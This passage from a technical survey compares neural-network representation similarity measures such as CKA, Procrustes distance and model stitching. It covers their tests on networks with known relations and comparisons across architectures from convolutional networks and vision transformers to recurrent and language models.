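Smith and colleagues' coloured digits would make a suitable test of whether shared classes are enough for a swap to work. A researcher could take anchors from the images in which colour and digit go together, connect the colour network's encoder to a digit decoder, and test the pair both on images of that kind and on digits with random colours. If the swap worked on the first kind and failed on the second, shared classes would have been enough.

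## How the measures behave on tests with known answers

Smith and colleagues could tell that stitching had given a misleading result because they had chosen which features each network would learn. The same approach can test any similarity measure. A researcher builds networks whose relation is known from how they were built, computes the measure for each pair, and checks whether the scores follow that relation. Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test was a simple version of this approach.

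### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a measure should be sensitive, meaning its score should change when a representation loses something that matters, and specific, meaning its score should not change in response to differences that don't matter, such as a different random seed.

The tests covered CKA, projection-weighted CCA and an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. To compute the Procrustes distance, a researcher centers both activation matrices, scales each so that its squared entries sum to 1, rotates one to lie as close as possible to the other, and adds up the squared differences that remain. The distance lies between 0 and 2 and, like CKA, is unaffected by rotation, uniform scaling and constant shifts.

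The specificity test used pairs of BERT models, which are transformers trained to fill in missing words, that differed only in their random seed. By projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of the first. CKA separated layer 7 of the second model from layers as close as 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes distinguished layers once they were four or five apart.

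To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from a BERT layer, starting with those of least variance, and trained a linear classifier on the rest to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a measure as detecting the damage once the distance it gave between the damaged and original layers exceeded the distance it usually gave between two seeds. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, where the classifier had 80% accuracy before any deletion and guessing gives 50%.

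| Measure | Components deleted before it detects the damage | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA detected the damage only when about 23 of the layer's 768 components were left. The four-input example shows why. If network X has the features 3a and b, deleting b removes a tenth of the variance and half of the features. CKA between the original and the damaged version is still 0.994, but the Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.10. Ding and colleagues explain that when two layers have the same principal directions, Procrustes adds up the squared differences between their singular values (the square roots of the variances, up to a constant), so the smaller components affect it more than they affect CKA.

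These tests depend on the assumption that seeds don't matter. To avoid relying on it, Ding and colleagues replaced it with a measurement of what each representation can do:

1. Collect representations that differ in seed, layer or the number of deleted components.
2. Measure the accuracy each one supports, and take the most accurate as the reference.
3. For every other representation, record its accuracy gap from the reference and its distance from the reference according to the similarity measure.
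4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the gaps and the distances. It is 1 if both put the representations in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The table gives the correlations for BERT models. The models in the last three rows were trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and their accuracy was measured on sentence pairs chosen to be unusually difficult.

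| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seed and layer | matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| seed and deleted components | film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| seed of the further training | pairs that share words but don't follow | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| seeds of both stages of training | pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
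| seeds of both stages of training | pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row shows that some differences between seeds are real. The 100 models in that test performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the difficult pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances computed from activations on ordinary sentences partly predicted which models would fail on the difficult pairs, which a measure that ignored seed differences could not have done.

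No measure worked well in the last two rows, or on 100 ResNets tested on 19 kinds of corrupted image, where the average correlation was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these cases, or that two sources of seed variation are harder to account for than one. They favoured Procrustes because it was the best measure or close to it in the other tests.

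### The rerun with direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity repeated the procedure on image classifiers and added direct matching, the form of stitching whose layer reproduces the receiver's own activations. They trained ResNet-18s and small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and ImageNet. They again compared the measures with the accuracy of a linear classifier on each representation. They varied the number of components kept in the sensitivity test, and the seed and layer in the specificity test. The table gives Spearman's correlations, with direct matching scored by the accuracy of the hybrid.

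| Data and network | Sensitivity: CKA | Procrustes | Direct matching | Specificity: CKA | Procrustes | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| House numbers, ResNet | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| House numbers, transformer | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | about 0 | 0.89 |
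| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet, transformer | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Direct matching was more sensitive than CKA and Procrustes in every row, and its specificity was similar to or higher than CKA's. On CIFAR-10 ResNets, CKA's sensitivity fell with depth, from 0.83 and 0.86 in the fifth and sixth blocks to 0.62 and 0.58 in the last two, while direct matching's stayed at or above 0.87. Projection-weighted CCA was more sensitive than direct matching in three of the six settings, but its specificity dropped to 0.42 for transformers trained on house numbers.

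Procrustes did much worse than in the original tests, perhaps partly because of how the data was laid out. Balogh and Jelasity computed CKA with one row per image, but Procrustes with one row per grid position or patch.

This comparison also favored direct matching. The measures were judged against how accurately a linear classifier sorts the activations into classes, and direct matching's score was how accurately a hybrid network sorts inputs into the same classes. The two would agree to some extent whatever the geometry. When Balogh and Jelasity removed this overlap by scoring direct matching on the distance between activations, its sensitivity was still 0.75 to 0.91. But its specificity fell to 0.41 for the house-number transformers, and it had no significant correlation for the ImageNet ResNets.

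Any test based on accuracy has another weakness. Two representations can support the same accuracy using different features, and a measure then scores worse for distinguishing them.

### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, broadened the yardstick. They ran 24 measures through six tests, using 14 architectures and seven data sets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of the tests use the networks' predictions:

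- Does the score fall as the accuracy gap between two networks widens?
- Does it fall as their predictions on individual inputs diverge?

The other four rely on how the researchers built or arranged the representations:

- Networks trained on true labels should differ from networks trained on partly or wholly random ones.
- Networks should differ if an added clue gave away the label more reliably in one network's training data than in the other's.
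- Networks should differ if one trained on more heavily altered inputs.
- Within a network, nearby layers should be more alike than distant ones.

The table shows results for BERT on film reviews and for a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. Jaccard similarity is the overlap between an input's nearest neighbours in the two networks, averaged over inputs. A figure in the random-label, clue or alteration rows is 1 if every pair of networks from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. The figures in the other rows are rank correlations.

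| Test | CKA, BERT | CKA, ResNet | Procrustes, BERT | Procrustes, ResNet | Jaccard, BERT | Jaccard, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | −0.06 | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Added clue | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Altered inputs | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
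| Order of layers | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

No measure did best in all three domains. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best on images, and neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tried new measures on the same benchmark, still describes performance as very task-dependent.

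The clue test is the most similar to the coloured-digit experiment. For the ResNets, CKA perfectly separated networks that had learned to rely on the clue to different degrees, whereas ordinary stitching had easily joined Smith and colleagues' colour and digit networks. But the networks were easier to separate because Klabunde and colleagues put random clues on the test images. A network that follows the clue then arranges the images differently from one that ignores it. If the clue and the true class had always agreed, the two arrangements could have been very similar.

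ReSi has limits that matter for comparing networks of different designs. Its tests use only the last hidden layer of classifiers, and each ranking of measures comes from networks of a single architecture. Ding and colleagues also listed different architectures as a variation for others to test. The ReSi researchers acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns, so a test's known answer is sometimes an assumption. ReSi's 24 measures don't include trained stitching or relative representations as such.

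### What the theorems guarantee

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, connect alignment to stitching with an inequality. Suppose the stitching layer is linear, the loss is squared error, and the receiver's later layers are κ-Lipschitz, which means that moving their input by some distance moves their output by at most κ times that distance. Let R be the intact receiver's error. Let δ be the average squared distance between the receiver's activations and the best linear reconstruction of them from the sender's. Then the error of the best hybrid satisfies

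√(hybrid error) ≤ √R + κ√δ.

The hybrid's mean squared error is at most (√R + κ√δ)², where R is the receiver's own error, δ is the reconstruction error in the activations, and κ limits how much the receiver's later layers can amplify that error. If R is 0.04, δ is 0.01 and κ is 1, the hybrid's error is at most 0.3² = 0.09. If κ is 10, the limit is 1.2² = 1.44, which may be higher than the error from guessing. A small mismatch in the activations therefore guarantees a good stitch only if the later layers don't amplify it much.

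The quantity δ is related to CKA but differs from it. With the notation from the section on CKA, where the sender has directions uᵢ and the receiver has directions vⱼ with variances μⱼ,

δ = Σⱼ μⱼ(1 − Σᵢ(uᵢ·vⱼ)²).

δ measures the receiver's variance that the sender's directions don't account for. CKA can be high even when the sender lacks one of the receiver's weaker directions. Insulla and colleagues conclude that aligned representations can be stitched but that stitchable ones need not be aligned. The first part of that conclusion is exact when CKA equals 1, since one set of activations is then a rotated and rescaled copy of the other and δ is 0. A score slightly below 1 doesn't guarantee this.

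Insulla and colleagues also prove that when the receiver's remaining part is a linear layer, stitching gives no information about the receiver's representation. A linear stitching layer followed by a linear layer can produce any linear map from the sender's activations to the outputs, provided the receiver has enough units. The hybrid's error then equals that of the best linear classifier on the sender's activations. This helps explain why stitches just before the final classifier succeed readily, as when the birdsong network sorted photographs.

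Harvey and colleagues prove a related guarantee for the Procrustes distance. The distance limits how much the best linear readouts from two networks can differ, so when it is small, the same targets can be read off both layers in much the same way. Similar readouts imply a small distance only when the layers have few effective dimensions.

Neither result covers the information two networks hold about a particular task. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines two representations as functionally similar for a task if neither adds information about the answer once the other is known. The paper proves that this holds exactly when each can be stitched perfectly into the other, assuming that each network's later layers make the best possible use of their own activations.

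A single successful stitch does not show that two networks are equivalent. In a version of the four-input example, each input is its own class. Network X has the features a and b, which together identify the input, while a second network has only a and has to guess between two inputs. The second network's later layers work as well with X's features as with their own, because X has a. In the other direction, X's later layers receive a without b, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

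Even perfect stitches in both directions don't prove that two networks use the same features, as Smith and colleagues' colour and digit networks showed.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* also compared CKA with a direct measure of how well rotating and uniformly rescaling one layer reproduces another. For fully connected networks, the researchers computed the share of variance reproduced in each direction and took the lower value. Its squared correlation with CKA was 0.94, against 0.65 for SVCCA. CKA is therefore a good estimate of how close two layers are to being rotated and rescaled copies of each other, at least in such networks. The paper did not test transformers or pairs of different architectures.

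### When function and representation come apart

The inequality limits how badly a stitch can perform when activations match, but no similar bound limits how much activations can differ when two networks compute the same function. Braun and colleagues derived all the optimal weights for their two-layer linear networks, and most of these solutions allow hidden geometries as arbitrary as the elephant.

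To see the effect on similarity scores, they moved networks at random through this set, changing the weights continuously while keeping the output the same. As the networks moved, the correlation between two networks' similarity tables fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not they computed the same function. A linear decoder trained on the hidden activations at the start soon stopped working.

Predicting one network's activations from another's by linear regression was equally unreliable. Its success depended mainly on how much irrelevant information the source network kept. A network that kept nearly everything about its inputs could predict the activations of a network with a different function quite well, but one that kept only what its task needed did poorly at predicting the activations of a network that computed the same function and kept more information.

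The cost of noise explains why resistance to noise in the weights fixes the geometry, while resistance to noise in the inputs does not. Write W₁ and W₂ for the two layers' weights and X for the matrix of inputs. Noise in W₂ disturbs the output in proportion to the size of the hidden activations, and noise in W₁ in proportion to the size of W₂. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error is proportional to

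‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖².

Noise in the inputs, by contrast, adds an error proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖². This error depends only on the function the network computes, so it is the same for every representation of that function.

For example, take a network that copies two uncorrelated inputs, whose squares each sum to 1 over the data. Its first layer multiplies the second input by a factor *s*, and its second layer divides it by *s*. The output is the same for every *s*, and so is the loss added by input noise. Weight noise adds a loss of 2 + *s*² + 1/*s*², which is 4 at *s* = 1 and 11.1 at *s* = 3. CKA between the networks with *s* = 1 and *s* = 3 is 0.78. If both networks had to be as robust as possible to weight noise, both would have *s* = 1 and CKA would be 1.

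Even under such pressure, a network's similarity table depends on what training minimises. Minimising the size of the hidden activations and the second layer's weights gives one unique table, and minimising the size of all the weights gives a different one unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Two networks with the same function could therefore consistently score below 1 only because their training penalised different things.

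Braun and colleagues checked the result on a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted label of every training image stayed the same. They also rescaled units, duplicated them or added useless ones, which leaves the function exactly unchanged. But when they added noise to the weights, test error rose faster than in the original network. It rose least with duplicated units, because their noise partly averaged out.

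### Which verdicts can conflict

CKA can be high when stitching fails and low when stitching works perfectly. The earlier table of stretched features contains examples of both, once the receiver has a task. In the table below, the receiver's later layers output one feature of its activations, which is the right answer.

| Sender's features | Receiver's features | Right answer | CKA | Best stitch |
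|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a, b | 3a, c | c | 0.99 | no better than always answering 0 |
| a, 3b | a, 3c | a | 0.01 | perfect |

In the first row, the networks share their dominant feature, so CKA is almost 1. But the task depends on c, which is uncorrelated with everything the sender represents, so no affine map can produce it. The hybrid's mean squared error is 1, which equals the limit given by Insulla and colleagues' inequality, since R is 0 and κ and δ are both 1. In the second row, the dominant features differ, but the receiver does not use its own dominant feature, and the stitching layer can pass on the feature a.

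The damaged BERT layer is a real case of the first kind. After nearly 97% of its components were removed, its CKA with the original was still at least as high as that of a model trained from another seed, but the best linear classifier on it was about 17 points less accurate. A linear stitch followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, so no such stitch could recover that loss. Bansal and colleagues' self-supervised and ordinary ResNets are a case of the second kind, because they stitched well despite low CKA at some layers.

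CKA and stitching give conflicting results because CKA weights directions by their variance and ignores the task, while a stitch depends only on the directions that the receiving network uses. Extreme inputs can add to the conflict by distorting CKA, and out-of-distribution activations can add to it by helping task loss matching succeed.

In fully connected layers, if CKA is exactly 1 on all relevant inputs, an affine stitch can fail only because it was poorly fitted. In convolutional networks, a stitch can fail even when CKA is 1 if one network's grid positions are shuffled.

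## What the measures find when the architectures differ

The tests with known answers compared networks of the same architecture. When architectures differ, nobody knows in advance which layers should match or how similar two good networks should be. Agreement between two networks is more informative when their designs are further apart. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are two sizes of one family and use the same kinds of layer. Inception and ResNet are both convolutional, but Inception applies filters of several sizes in parallel. A ResNet and a vision transformer are further apart still, because they belong to different families.

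### Making the activations comparable

CKA and relative representations need one vector per input from each network. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of activations, which a researcher can flatten into one vector or average over its positions. Many vision transformers have a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and feeds the classifier, and the researcher can record that token alone. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* used the layer before the classifier for most supervised networks, the final grid averaged over positions for self-supervised convolutional networks, and the class token for vision transformers. This follows normal practice for each kind of model, but it means that the type of layer varies with the type of training. The paper concedes that the layer used for self-supervised models may be less closely related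 to the models' task behaviour.

A stitching layer has to convert the sender's grid to the size of the receiver's. When the sender's grid was larger, Hernandez and colleagues shrank it with filters of 2×2, 4×4 or similar size. When the sender's grid was smaller, they copied each value into a block of cells and then applied a 1×1 convolution. Shrinking can lose information that copying preserves. They note that this fits their finding that late sender layers, which have small grids, stitched well into early receiver layers while the reverse failed. Part of that asymmetry may therefore come from the conversion.

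Researchers also have to choose which layers to compare. Some compute a heatmap of all layer pairs, some compare layers at the same relative depth, and some use only the final layer. Reporting the best pair from a heatmap inflates the score because it is the highest of many, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

Language models read text as tokens, pieces cut by a program called a tokenizer. Two models' tokenizers may cut the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so tables with one row per token don't line up. Researchers usually record the last token's activations or an average over tokens, and this choice can determine the result. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, first averaged over all tokens and found a cosine of about 1.000 between almost any two words, even words chosen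 at random. In models that read from left to right, the first token's activations were so large that they dominated the average whatever the text. Leaving that token out of the average solved the problem.

### Linear maps between convolutional networks

Draper, Beveridge and McNeely-White (2020), in *Inception and ResNet features are (almost) equivalent*, found that an affine map can approximate either network's features from the other's. Inception seemed to extract everything ResNet did, while ResNet extracted most but not all of what Inception did. They suggest that the training set may matter more than the convolutional architecture.

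McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, extended the test to ten convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, with 5 to 89 million parameters. They used the vector just before the final classifier, so they didn't have to match spatial grids. For each ordered pair, they fitted a linear map from one network's vectors to the other's, using the 1.3 million training images. They passed the mapped vectors to the second network's classifier and measured accuracy on new images. The table shows some of the results.

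| Source of the features | Own classifier | MobileNet-v2's classifier | PNASNet's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1 | 71.1% | 68.2% | 65.4% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 69.7% |
| ResNet-v2 | 78.7% | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| PNASNet, untrained | 0.1% | 4.7% | 5.5% |

Across all pairs of trained networks, the median loss was 1.9% of the source network's accuracy and the worst was 11.6%. The untrained network shows that a linear map plus a good classifier can't make up for poor features.

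A good score after mapping would mean little if the researchers had fitted the map to maximize accuracy, because a linear map just before a linear classifier can reproduce the source network's outputs whatever the receiver's features are. McNeely-White and colleagues give such a map, C₂⁺C₁, where C₁ and C₂ are the classifier matrices of the source and receiver, and C₂⁺ is the pseudoinverse of C₂. It works whenever the rows of C₂ are linearly independent.

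McNeely-White and colleagues therefore fitted their maps to the activations alone, without labels or classifiers. As a check, they mapped trained networks to the untrained PNASNet, and accuracy fell to about 0.08%, which is chance level.

Shared labels can still influence the result when a map is fitted to activations. All ten networks had learned the same 1,000 classes, so class clusters alone could account for part of the match. The same paper's experiment on faces is more informative because it tests the networks on people they have never seen. Four networks turned a photograph of a face into a vector of 512 numbers, which was used to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Two of the networks shared an architecture but had learned from different data sets, and the other two had different architectures but the same data. The researchers fitted each map on 2,700 pairs of photographs,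 with both photographs in a pair showing the same person.

Comparing one network's vector directly with another's gave nearly random answers. With a map between the networks, accuracy was 98.1% to 99.0%, compared with 98.7% to 99.5% for the networks alone. The loss looks small because the task is easy, but in the worst case accuracy fell from 99.47% to 98.48%, which nearly triples the number of errors. Still, these networks have more in common than a list of classes.

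### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) made the first detailed comparison of convolutional networks and vision transformers in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* They trained most of their models on JFT-300M, a very large collection of photographs. They then computed CKA between every layer of a ResNet and every layer of a transformer, using the unbiased estimator for its sums.

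The lower half of the ResNet's 60 layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The transformer's final layers were unlike any ResNet layer. The transformer's early and late layers were also much more similar to each other than the ResNet's were.

Attention explains part of the difference, because it can draw on the whole image from the first layer. Raghu and colleagues measured the average distance over which each attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer) gathered information. The first layers had both local and global heads. They then grouped the first block's heads from most local to most global and computed CKA between each group and the ResNet's early layers. CKA fell steadily as the distance grew, so the similarity between the early layers came mainly from the most local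 heads, which behaved most like convolutions.

The researchers suggest that the unmatched final layers mainly process the class token, which a ResNet doesn't have. In the first half of the transformer, the skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) carried the class token forward with little change while the layers altered the patches. In the second half, the pattern reversed. Part of the mismatch may therefore reflect how a transformer assembles its answer rather than which visual features it has learned.

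The skip connections also make the transformer's layers resemble one another. When Raghu and colleagues trained transformers without them in one block, the layers before that block became unlike those after it. Removing them from a middle block reduced performance by 4%, so this small change affected the CKA heatmap far more than it affected performance.

The match between families also depends on the training data. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in their early layers. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) repeated the CKA comparison with small data sets and found that the transformer needed more layers than in the earlier comparison to reach a representation like the ResNet's. Any claim that a transformer layer corresponds to a particular ResNet layer therefore holds only for a particular amount of training data.

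### Training objective against architecture

With only a few models, it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the architecture or from something else about the training. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compares 64 models, of which 24 are convolutional networks and 40 are transformers. Thirty were trained on labels, 20 by self-supervision, and 14 by matching images to their captions.

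The researchers computed linear CKA between every pair of models on each of 23 image collections. To test whether the model pairs that scored high on one collection also scored high on another, they correlated the scores for each pair of collections. The correlations averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The table shows how they varied with the models' properties.

| Property | Effect on consistency |
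|---|---|
| Training objective | largest: highest for self-supervised models, lowest between supervised and image-caption models |
| Architecture | no significant difference between the two families; slightly lower for pairs that mix them |
| Size | somewhat higher for models of similar size |
| Amount of training data | small, and hard to separate from the objective |

Two models could be consistently unlike each other, so consistency does not show that they are similar. The evidence on similarity comes from a plot that arranges the models by their CKA scores. On all three collections plotted, the image-caption models and most self-supervised models formed separate clusters, and the researchers saw no obvious clusters by architecture or size. Image-caption models were also the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture.

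Models with different training objectives often also had different training data, which complicates the result. For instance, only image-caption models were trained on billions of images, and every model trained on the larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, was supervised. As a control, the researchers compared each of six reference models with the groups of other models. The six were a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each of the three objectives. In these comparisons, the objective still mattered more than the architecture.

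The subject of the training images also matters. Four convolutional architectures each came in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and one on photographs of places. Similarities among the networks trained on places were more consistent across image collections than similarities among the ImageNet networks. The researchers suggest that a narrower subject leaves fewer ways to solve the task. If so, consistency could be a sign of specialisation rather than of a general representation of the world.

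### Features that occur together

Two architectures can get a high CKA score even if they use different features, as long as those features tend to appear in the same pictures. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of one network that responds to cats' ears and another that responds to cats' tails. Most photographs with one contain the other, so the networks' activations rise and fall together.

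Jones and colleagues addressed this by removing from the images whatever a network ignores. They take photographs of a cat and of something from another class, such as a toucan, and adjust the toucan's pixels until the network's activations match those for the cat. If the network recognizes cats by their tails, this should produce a toucan with a cat's tail, and a network that uses ears would not respond to that tail. The method resembles the image generation in invariance-aware stitching, except that it starts from a photograph instead of noise.

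CKA between nine architectures averaged 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and was much lower on the altered images. But *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, the 2022 paper that Jones's article summarises, also found that similarity between architectures rises with adversarial robustness. It concludes that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, regardless of architecture.

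The low scores of ordinary networks may not mean that the networks respond differently to visible features such as ears and tails. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* shows that for networks without adversarial training, the altered images look almost identical to the starting photograph. Tiny pixel changes were enough to imitate a cat in one network, and other networks may fail to respond because such changes are specific to that network.

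The same 2025 paper tested how widely the claim about robust networks holds. It covered three data sets, with five levels of robustness on the two ImageNet sets and fewer on CIFAR-10. It used four measures: CKA, Procrustes, the overlap of nearest neighbours, and a comparison of the shapes that the activations form.

| Test | Full ImageNet | ImageNet, 100 classes, and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of representations, ordinary images | rises with robustness on all four measures | no clear rise, except for nearest neighbours |
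| Similarity of representations, altered images | rises | rises |

On ordinary images, the networks' average agreement on the predicted class fell as robustness increased. On full ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour measure gave slightly lower similarity for images on which two networks disagreed than for images on which they agreed, but the three other measures gave higher similarity. The researchers trace the disagreement to the final classification layer, because retraining that layer on top of the frozen networks made predictions more alike. Robust training seems to make architectures rely on more similar features, but the result falls short of a universal representation, and on ordinary images it depends on the data set.

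### Recurrent networks

Researchers can analyse how recurrent networks compute, which makes it easier to see what a geometric measure can miss. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three small tasks. The networks covered four architectures, two activation functions (ReLU and tanh), three widths, four strengths of weight penalty and 30 seeds. They compared hidden states mainly with SVCCA, and CKA gave similar results. In all three tasks, the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function.

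They then compared the networks' dynamics. A fixed point is a hidden state that the network's update leaves unchanged, or nearly so. In one task the network received occasional pulses on three channels and had to remember the sign of the last pulse on each. There are 2³ = 8 possible memories, and a typical trained network had eight stable fixed points, roughly at the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lay between them, and from these the state moves towards one of the corners. The researchers started each network 100 times near each fixed point and used where it ended up to build a table of transition probabilities. By this measure, all the architectures had very similar solutions.

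| Task | Hidden-state geometry | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Remember three signs | clusters by architecture and activation function | very similar across architectures |
| Produce a sine wave at a requested frequency | clusters by both | no systematic difference |
| Add up one of two noisy signals | clusters by both | little clustering by architecture, some by activation function |

Some of this agreement was unavoidable. A network needs eight distinct lasting states to hold eight memories reliably, so the task determines much of the layout. The comparison also left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were under 10% of the networks in the memory task. The result is still a good example of networks that compute in the same way but differ in geometry.

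In the adding task, trained ReLU networks were more similar, by SVCCA, to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. The score depended more on the activation function than on whether the network could do the task.

### Transformers and Mamba

Mamba is a language model architecture that, instead of using attention, reads text one token at a time and carries a summary, called its state, from each position to the next. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a transformer using sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. These features are often easier to interpret than single units. Most features were similar in the two models.

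They also compared circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a particular operation. An induction circuit continues a repeated pattern. For example, if "Ada" was followed by "Lovelace" earlier in a text, it predicts "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". Mamba's induction circuits had a similar structure to the transformer's, except that Mamba writes the information about a token into its state at the next position.

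This comparison is made feature by feature, so it is more direct evidence about shared concepts than a single score for a whole layer. The shift by one position also shows how a similarity test could go wrong. The usual stitching layer for token sequences applies the same affine map at each position and can't move information between positions, so the stitch could fail when both models represent the same information but one does so a position later.

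### Untrained language models as a baseline

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. They describe the models as coming from eight architectural families, such as Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma, but all 16 are transformers. The models differ in their training data, tokenizers, number of layers and details of their attention, so the study provides little evidence about fundamentally different designs.

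The researchers also compared randomly initialised copies of the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the last token of each problem, then computed linear CKA and the overlap between each problem's five nearest neighbours in the two models.

| Pairs of models | CKA | Overlap of nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained | 0.612 | 0.435 |

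An untrained baseline keeps the same architecture, widths, inputs, and choice of layer and token, so any similarity it shows must come from these rather than from learning. Shuffling the inputs, as in null calibration, controls only for chance agreement, and two untrained networks that process the same text can agree far more than chance. In a transformer with random weights, attention is spread fairly evenly, so the last token's activations are roughly a mixture of all the tokens in the problem. Problems from the same collection share wording and format, so two untrained networks will probably both place them close together.

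Usama and Chang conclude that training drives models apart from a shared starting point and that much of the similarity between them comes from their architecture. Their results support the second claim better than the first, because CKA between trained models depends heavily on which layers are compared. In the middle layers it is 0.944, which is above the average for untrained models. They also split each model at the first layer where a linear classifier can predict whether the model will answer correctly. CKA between models is 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it.

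A drop in CKA during training also doesn't mean that the networks learned nothing in common. In the four-input example, suppose that two untrained networks both have the features a and b, so their CKA is 1. Training then gives one network 3a and c, and the other 3b and c. Their CKA falls to 1/82, or about 0.01, although both have learned c. To show that two networks learned the same thing, a researcher would have to look for features that both trained networks have and neither untrained one does.

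Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They link the general pattern to attention, which was more spread out on hard problems. If that is right, some of the similarity between trained models has the same source as the similarity between untrained ones.

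Cárdenas Piepereit ran a smaller version of the untrained comparison on two models whose designs differ more. In Qwen2-0.5B, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, while in the FLAN-T5 encoder, the part of that model compared, each token can attend to those on both sides. The inputs were 24 pairs of words with related meanings. The figures are for the middle layers, and all three measures are higher for more similar models.

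| Measure | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

By CKA and Procrustes, the untrained models were much more alike than the trained ones, but they had hardly any neighbours in common. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the trained models' low scores to a few units with very large activations. The untrained models probably scored high because there were so few inputs. With at most 48 words and layers of several hundred units, ordinary CKA would give two unrelated layers of independent units a score above 0.9.

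In Usama and Chang's study, by contrast, the untrained models shared neighbours. One likely reason is that long problems have words in common, and a random network can preserve that overlap. A list of unrelated-looking words has no such overlap to preserve. An untrained baseline therefore has to use the same inputs as the trained comparison, and a score that ignores the size of activations is a useful second check.

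The measures also differed on the effect of architecture. CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 between the three models that process text from left to right (Qwen2, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) and at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. The nearest-neighbour ranges overlapped, at 0.19 to 0.43 among the three models and 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5.

### Moving activations between language models

Cárdenas Piepereit then tested whether one model could use another's activations, as in stitching. A small neural network learned to turn the source model's middle-layer activations for a question into the target model's activations for the same question, which is direct matching with a nonlinear map. For each of 20 new questions, Cárdenas Piepereit checked whether the network's output was closer to the target's activations for that question than to its activations for the other 19, which would happen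 5% of the time by chance.

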